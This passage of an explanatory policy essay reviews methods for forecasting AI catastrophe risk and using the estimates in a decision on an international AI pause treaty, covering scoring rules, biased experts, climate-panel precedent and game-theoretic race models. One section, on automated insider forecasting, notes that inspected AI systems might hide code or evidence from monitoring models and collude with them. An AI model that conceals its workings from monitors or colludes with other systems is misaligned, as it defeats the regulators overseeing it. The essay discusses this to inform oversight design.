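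Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One ties the forecaster's pay to how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker and adds an ordinary accuracy score. This gives her a reason to want a good decision, but the government would still have to wait decades to see the result. The other bases her pay on an unbiased estimate of the squared distance between her forecast, f, and the true probability. A single outcome can't provide such an estimate for an event that either happens or doesn't. With two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, the product (f − y₁)(f − y₂) averages to the squared distance, but the next fifty years will produce only one outcome.

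### Experts who want a particular decision

Some panel members will care much more about the treaty than about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain is too likely. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would gain from an indoor ceremony.

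Suppose the forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of rain, the mayor will move a ceremony indoors if he reports at least 25%, and his family will give him $50 if she moves it. If the mayor pays him $100 multiplied by one minus his Brier penalty, reporting 25% costs him an average of 25 cents. She would have to raise the $100 to $20,000 before the lie stopped being profitable. Boutilier's cheaper solution is for the mayor to pay him for his score as before and add $50 if the ceremony stays in the park, so that he no longer cares where she holds it.

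The method works if the decision-maker knows exactly what the expert stands to gain. Otherwise, Boutilier can only put upper bounds on the expert's incentive to misreport, the size of the misreport, and the resulting harm to the decision. A panel could in theory compensate an AI company's employee for the fall in the value of her shares if governments sign the treaty, but it could not compensate someone who believes the treaty would lower the risk by one percentage point, an expected saving of at least 8 million lives. Such a person might feel morally obliged to exaggerate if doing so made the treaty more likely.

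A large panel limits how much any one member can change the mean forecast. If one of 25 members raises her no-treaty forecast from 14% to 30%, the mean rises by only 0.64 percentage points. But the panel's size gives little protection if many members want the same decision. The organisers should ask members to declare their financial interests and their public positions on a treaty, and show the government how the forecasts differ between members with a stake and those without.

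### Automated forecasts as a regulatory trigger

AI systems could make short-term forecasts so often that some could soon be checked against outcomes. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government or an outside agency run a group of forecasting models with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each model would forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company's current plans went ahead. If the forecast probability rose above a set level, regulators would pause development. They would let it resume once the forecast probability of disaster after resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

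Abaluck wants these questions to be as precise as a betting contract. His example is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029, if OpenAI widely releases a future GPT-7 model a year earlier without enhanced biological safeguards. The incident counts only if access to the model was a substantial cause.

Before anyone relied on the models, they would have to forecast more frequent events accurately, such as release dates, test results and minor security failures, and beat superforecasters and prediction markets on the same questions. According to Abaluck's analysis, the best language models forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. Alexander rates them more favourably. Access to company secrets might let the models match superforecasters.

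This kind of testing would work much better for release dates than for disasters. A model that is accurate about events with a 30% chance could still be wrong by a factor of ten about an event with a 0.1% chance. The trigger would also prevent some of the most important tests, because if regulators paused development whenever the forecast passed 1%, nobody would find out whether the forecasts above 1% had been right. After several pauses and no disasters, companies would say the alarms had been false, regulators would say the pauses had prevented disasters, and no one could tell from the scores who was right.

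Companies would have a strong reason to hide evidence from the forecasting models, and the AI systems under inspection might too. Abaluck suggests audits and criminal penalties for deliberate concealment. He also suggests using forecasting models from several sources to make them less likely to collude with the systems they assess. He doubts anyone could completely prevent AI systems from hiding code. He does not settle on the level of risk that should trigger action, but he thinks a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly demand it immediately.

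Abaluck acknowledges that a government ideally needs to know how each possible regulation would change the risk, not just how large the risk is if development continues. He uses the simpler forecast because a regulation's effect depends heavily on its details. A treaty with a finished text would supply those details, so the models could estimate the coming year's risk with and without it. A panel could then compare those estimates with the annual hazards in its own model.

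## Reporting the estimates and using them in a treaty decision

Even if a panel words its questions carefully and rewards honest answers, a government may have no good reason to believe its estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think nobody has good reason to believe any published estimate of existential risk from AI. They don't object to forecasting the risk as an academic exercise, but they think governments should not base policy on the results.

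### The argument against using the probabilities

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain where it came from, especially if the policy is burdensome and some people bear much more of the burden than others.

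Forecasters usually explain a probability by pointing to similar past events, called a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

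A forecaster without a reference class can sometimes deduce a probability from theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. No such theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.

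That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and forecasters disagree widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The two authors argue that track records can't be used to decide who is right, because they are weak evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events.

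They also fear that if a government multiplies such a guess by an enormous loss, even a 1% risk to billions of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. They argue that governments should instead choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development because restrictions would probably increase the risk.

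### How well the argument holds up

The lack of a reference class is a more serious problem for estimates of the danger than for estimates of what a treaty would do, because past treaties offer some evidence about cheating and collapse. But that evidence can't replace knowledge of the danger. A treaty that removes a third of the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 would remove 4 percentage points if the tournament experts' median of 12% is right, and 0.7 points if the superforecasters' 2.13% is.

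Whether this disagreement matters depends on the treaty's cost. Dividing the government's inequality by the loss L gives

p0 − p1 > K / L.

The right-hand side is the break-even reduction, the smallest cut in risk that would justify the cost. Signing is justified on both groups' estimates if the break-even reduction is 0.5 points, and on neither if it is 5 points. The government has to choose between the two groups' estimates only if it lies between 0.7 and 4 points.

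Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no theory from which to deduce the risk. The year-by-year model doesn't supply one, because it applies exact formulas to people's judgments. It can reveal contradictions in a panel member's answers, but it can't show that the answers are correct.

Their conclusion is harder to accept, because a government that declines a treaty is also relying on a guess. If the break-even reduction is one percentage point, declining makes sense on expected losses only if the treaty would reduce the probability of catastrophe by less than that. An official who declines because "nobody can quantify the risk" makes the same choice as someone who is sure the reduction is below one point, but without stating a figure that others can question.

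One reader made a related reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, asking how they can be confident that restricting AI would increase the risk if the forecasts are so unreliable. Their claim means that p0 − p1 is negative, and it has no better reference class than the claims they reject.

They could answer with their principle that only people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their estimates. This is a strong argument against a treaty that would forbid research for decades. But allowing development also exposes people to a danger they may not have accepted, and they can reasonably disagree that it is small. Forecasts can't settle who bears the burden of proof, because people who see free development as the normal state of affairs will put it on the treaty's supporters, while people who see it as an experiment on the public will put it on the developers.

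The advice to choose policies that are useful at any level of risk would support an agreement on reporting AI accidents. It is little help in deciding on a treaty that is very costly if the danger is small and very valuable if it is large.

Readers can draw surprising conclusions from a probability estimate. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. A government needs to know what a 14% risk implies for its decision and how much evidence supports the estimate.

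### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to report that evidence. His brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you assume the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the *probability* is 1/3.

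For AI, an expert can divide her judgment into three parts that add up to one: her certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), her certainty that it won't (N), and her ignorance (I). Belief equals C, and plausibility equals C + I. The probability is

p = C / (C + N).

Two very different experts can then report the same probability:

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
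| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The expert with no ignorance believes she knows the odds exactly, as she would for a die whose sides she had all seen. Further research wouldn't change her answer, and a government that trusts her can use 25% directly in its inequality. The expert with 99.6% ignorance has almost no evidence. Her 25% means only that she has three times as much evidence against a catastrophe as for one. If a new study raised her N from 0.003 to 0.019, her probability would fall to 5%. A government that consults her therefore has much more reason to pay for research before it decides.

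Lohn also shows that people may disagree less about the case for catastrophe than their probabilities suggest. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the sceptics began at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. Both groups could hold a belief of 0.05%, if the sceptics' triplet is [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's is [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then differ only over how much evidence there is against a catastrophe, but nobody asked them, so this is only a possibility.

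The method also has problems. The formula for p ignores I, and splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into 49.9% instead of 25%. Combining experts' beliefs is even harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%, because both have some reason to expect one and neither has any reason not to. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on how the analyst treats the conflict between them. Lohn acknowledges that the results can be strange and that forecasters have had more practice with probabilities.

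The extra numbers are still useful for comparing the two cases. A panel member might answer:

| Case | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | [0.07, 0.43, 0.50] | 7% | 57% | 14% |
| With treaty | [0.01, 0.19, 0.80] | 1% | 81% | 5% |

The treaty lowers her probability of a catastrophe from 14% to 5% but raises its plausibility, because no country has ever lived under such a treaty and she has less evidence about what would happen. A minister who saw only the two probabilities would miss this. He also shouldn't subtract one plausibility from the other, because much of her ignorance, for instance about how AI systems form goals, is the same in both cases.

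It is simpler to ask forecasters about the decision itself: how strong is the evidence that the treaty would cut the risk by more than the break-even reduction, and how strong is the evidence that it wouldn't? A forecaster who answers [0.3, 0.1, 0.6] has three times as much evidence for the treaty as against it, but lacks most of the evidence she would need to be sure. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability and add these two questions about evidence. A panel should do this, since the questions take little extra effort.

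### What the climate panel did

Climate scientists once had a similar argument. In 2000 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. It gave no probability for any of them, because the scenarios' developers thought it was impossible to assign one.

Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that people have to assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all possible outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios.

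The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes both positions without choosing between them. People on Schneider's side say that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will assign their own, without the techniques experts use to control known biases. Their opponents say that when scientists dispute the models themselves, experts' probabilities may misrepresent how much anyone knows.

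In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues suggest starting with the policy instead of the forecast. Analysts would test each policy in thousands of imagined futures, find the futures in which it does badly, and report the few probabilities that would change the choice of policy. Lempert and colleagues admit that this method is also subjective, since someone must choose which models and futures to include.

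In the year-by-year model's starting case, for example, if the break-even reduction over fifty years is one percentage point, the treaty is worth signing as long as the hazard after the treaty collapses stays below about 0.46% a year, compared with 0.3% without a treaty. The government can then focus on whether a renewed race would be about 50% more dangerous than the one the treaty stopped.

The IPCC gives probabilities for how much the world would warm under a given emissions scenario, but not for the scenarios themselves. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, favour combining scenarios with conditional probabilities in this way, because people react to forecasts and their reactions are largely unpredictable. A treaty panel can likewise give the risk with and without a treaty, and leave out the chance that governments will sign. The parallel is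 imperfect, because physics determines much of what follows from a given level of emissions, while the effect of a treaty still depends on whether people obey it.

Other researchers have since estimated how probable the scenarios are. Ho, Budescu and Bosetti (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, asked experts for their estimates. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* uses economic models instead, and finds that SSP5-8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, is unlikely for the second half of the century. A reader who isn't told this could easily mistake the scenario for a forecast.

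The IPCC gives everyday words fixed meanings too. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. It rates its confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. A treaty panel should copy the confidence ratings but not rely on the likelihood terms. If a treaty cut the risk from 32% to 12%, a catastrophe would still be "unlikely", but a cut from 11% to 9% would make it "very unlikely".

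### What the reduction has to outweigh

The largest part of the treaty's cost K may be the delay in AI's benefits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. It considers only the interests of people now alive, who will all die eventually without some medical breakthrough. If superintelligence raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would increase their expected years of life even at a 97% risk of killing everyone, since 3% of 1,400 is 42.

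One reader objected that the same arithmetic would justify giving 3% of people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97%. Many people who find that monstrous will also doubt that expected years of life are the right measure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he left out other important considerations, including the interests of future generations.

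A treaty delays AI instead of forbidding it forever, so its cost in lives depends on how many deaths AI would have prevented during the delay. About 60 million people die each year. For a delay of 20 years, counting only lives, the break-even reductions are:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Deaths due to the delay | Break-even if a catastrophe kills 800 million | Break-even if it kills 8 billion |
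|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 million | 1.5 points | 0.15 points |
| 10% | 120 million | 15 points | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 600 million | 75 points | 7.5 points |

The illustrative treaty removes 4.9 points of risk over fifty years. If AI would prevent 1% of deaths, the treaty is worthwhile in both columns. If AI would prevent 10%, it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe kills nearly everyone, and if AI would prevent half, it is not worthwhile in either column. Counting future generations would make extinction a far greater loss and so strengthen the case for the treaty, but it would also raise the worry about Pascal's wager again. A panel can give governments the calculation both with and without future generations.

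Enforcement costs also belong in K, and they may rise over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which computing power keeps growing. At the start, a country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years of full compliance, it needs less than six, so inspectors have less than half as long to notice a violation. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 6.7% with a two-year pause that everyone obeys and 80% in a race. If the period of rapid AI progress lasts three years instead of 18 months, the risks are 26.1% and 87%. These results depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they suggest that inspections adequate in the first year may not be adequate in the third.

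### Signing now or waiting for evidence

A government could also postpone the decision until it knows more. Suppose it thinks AI is equally likely to be dangerous, in which case a treaty removes 8 points of risk, or safe, in which case it removes none. The treaty costs the equivalent of 3 points. In five years the government will know which is true, but by then more chips will be in circulation and a treaty would remove only 6 points. The net benefits, in points of risk, are:

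| Choice | AI is dangerous | AI is safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign now and stay in | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Wait five years, then decide | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sign now and leave after five years if AI is safe | 5 | −0.5 | 2.25 |

Signing a treaty with an exit option is better than waiting, and waiting is better than signing a permanent treaty. If delay would weaken the treaty further, so that it removed only 4 points, waiting would be worth 0.5 and signing even a permanent treaty now would be better. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is hard to leave because its exit conditions are so strict. A scheduled review might suit a government that is unsure about the danger, though it would also give impatient members a date around which to plan their exit.

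The example assumes that evidence will arrive. A pause in which nobody learns anything could increase the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows this with a model of a single AI laboratory, where risk builds up with the time the laboratory spends at each level of capability. If its computing power doesn't grow, a pause without learning only adds months of exposure. If its computing power grows during the pause, the laboratory passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.72 points in one example.

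*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to extremely fast AI progress once the agreement ends. That speed would reduce the danger if most of it comes from spending a long time with systems that nobody fully controls, but increase it if most of it comes from having too little time to react. A panel should ask its members which source of danger they expect to be greater.

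### Whether states would want to pause

A treaty also has to serve its members' interests, or they will leave it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), uses game theory to work out when a treaty would do so. In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if the winner raced, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both states. There is no such risk if the winner paused.

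Let r be the risk from racing, and C the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. If the states are equally strong and the winner takes everything, a state whose rival pauses does best to pause as well when

C ≥ (1 − e^(−r/σ)) / (2r) − 1.

Here σ measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. With σ at 0.1, the lowest value in the paper's examples, the formula and its counterpart for a rival that races give these thresholds for C:

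| Risk from racing | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

At a 15% risk, both states prefer a joint pause once they think a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. But if they think it is less than 8.9 times as bad, each will still race when it expects the other to, so they need a treaty they can trust. A higher risk makes pausing alone harder, because the model assumes that a state willing to take greater risks moves faster.

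The formula also gives the risk at which a joint pause becomes rational. This is 22% if a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, and 11% if it is twice as bad. If it is more than four times as bad, any risk is enough. Someone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than victory is good therefore reaches the same conclusion whether they put the risk at 5% or 15%.

This makes the origin of the 15% less important. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. But those researchers weren't describing a race between two states, and their median estimate for extinction was about 5%.

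Other assumptions matter more. If σ is 0.2, the threshold for a joint pause at a 15% risk falls from 1.6 to 0.8. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time, the weaker state joins a pause only if C is at least 3.6. The model also treats a pause as perfectly safe and lets each state choose only once, so it leaves out cheating and the collapse of a pause. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence.

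Aarne and Petrie ask instead whether a state that has already joined an agreement would cheat. Continued cooperation is worth 1, a safe victory is worth U, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing. If w is the first cheater's chance of winning the race that follows, cheating doesn't pay when the risk of catastrophe in that race is above

1 − 1 / (U × w).

| Cheater's chance of winning | Required risk if victory is worth 1.5 | Required risk if victory is worth 2 |
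|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 17% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% |

Good inspections expose a violation early, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning low. If inspections hold that chance to 60% and victory is worth 1.5, the agreement is stable even if nobody believes AI is dangerous. If victory is worth 2, as it might be to a state that hopes to dominate the others, the same inspections are enough only if the risk exceeds 17%.

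Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that assuming defeat is as bad as catastrophe makes agreements look more stable than they are. In their main example, where the cheater has a 74% chance of winning, valuing defeat at 0.3 instead of 0 would raise the risk required for a stable agreement from 10% to 16%.

The same calculation applies to joining. A leading state with an 80% chance of winning would refuse an equal agreement if it estimated the risk at below 17%. But if the weaker state's concessions raised the value of cooperation to the leader from 1 to 1.2, the leader would join if it estimated the risk at anything above zero.

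In both models, the risk of catastrophe needed for a pause ranges from zero to more than 20%, depending on how much leaders value victory and how quickly they expect to detect cheating. A panel estimate of 10% therefore isn't enough to tell whether states will keep a treaty. Leaders will also act on their own view of the risk, which may differ greatly from the panel's. Panel members can use the models to help estimate how likely the treaty is to collapse, but they shouldn't treat the models' risk thresholds as forecasts.

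### What to report

A report to governments should contain:

- The exact questions, the treaty text, the horizons and the date on which members answered.
- Every member's forecasts with and without the treaty, anonymously if necessary, and the reduction calculated for each member before any averaging.
- The mean, median and quartiles of those reductions, with separate figures for any opposing camps, for each profession and for members with a stake in the decision.
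- Separate results for deaths caused by AI, deaths from any cause and permanent loss of control.
- The break-even reduction under several assumptions about delayed benefits, enforcement costs and the number of deaths, and the share of members whose forecasts exceed it.
- The evidence that the treaty would reduce the risk by that much, the evidence that it wouldn't, and what nobody knows, with a confidence rating for each main finding.
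- The inputs to the year-by-year model, and the value at which each would reverse the decision.
- A comparison of signing now, signing with a scheduled review and waiting, with the events that would lead members to change their forecasts.
- The best arguments on each side in the members' own words, including those of members whose forecasts are far from the rest.
- How the organisers chose the panel, and how much the answers changed with the wording, the order of the questions or a dummy treaty.
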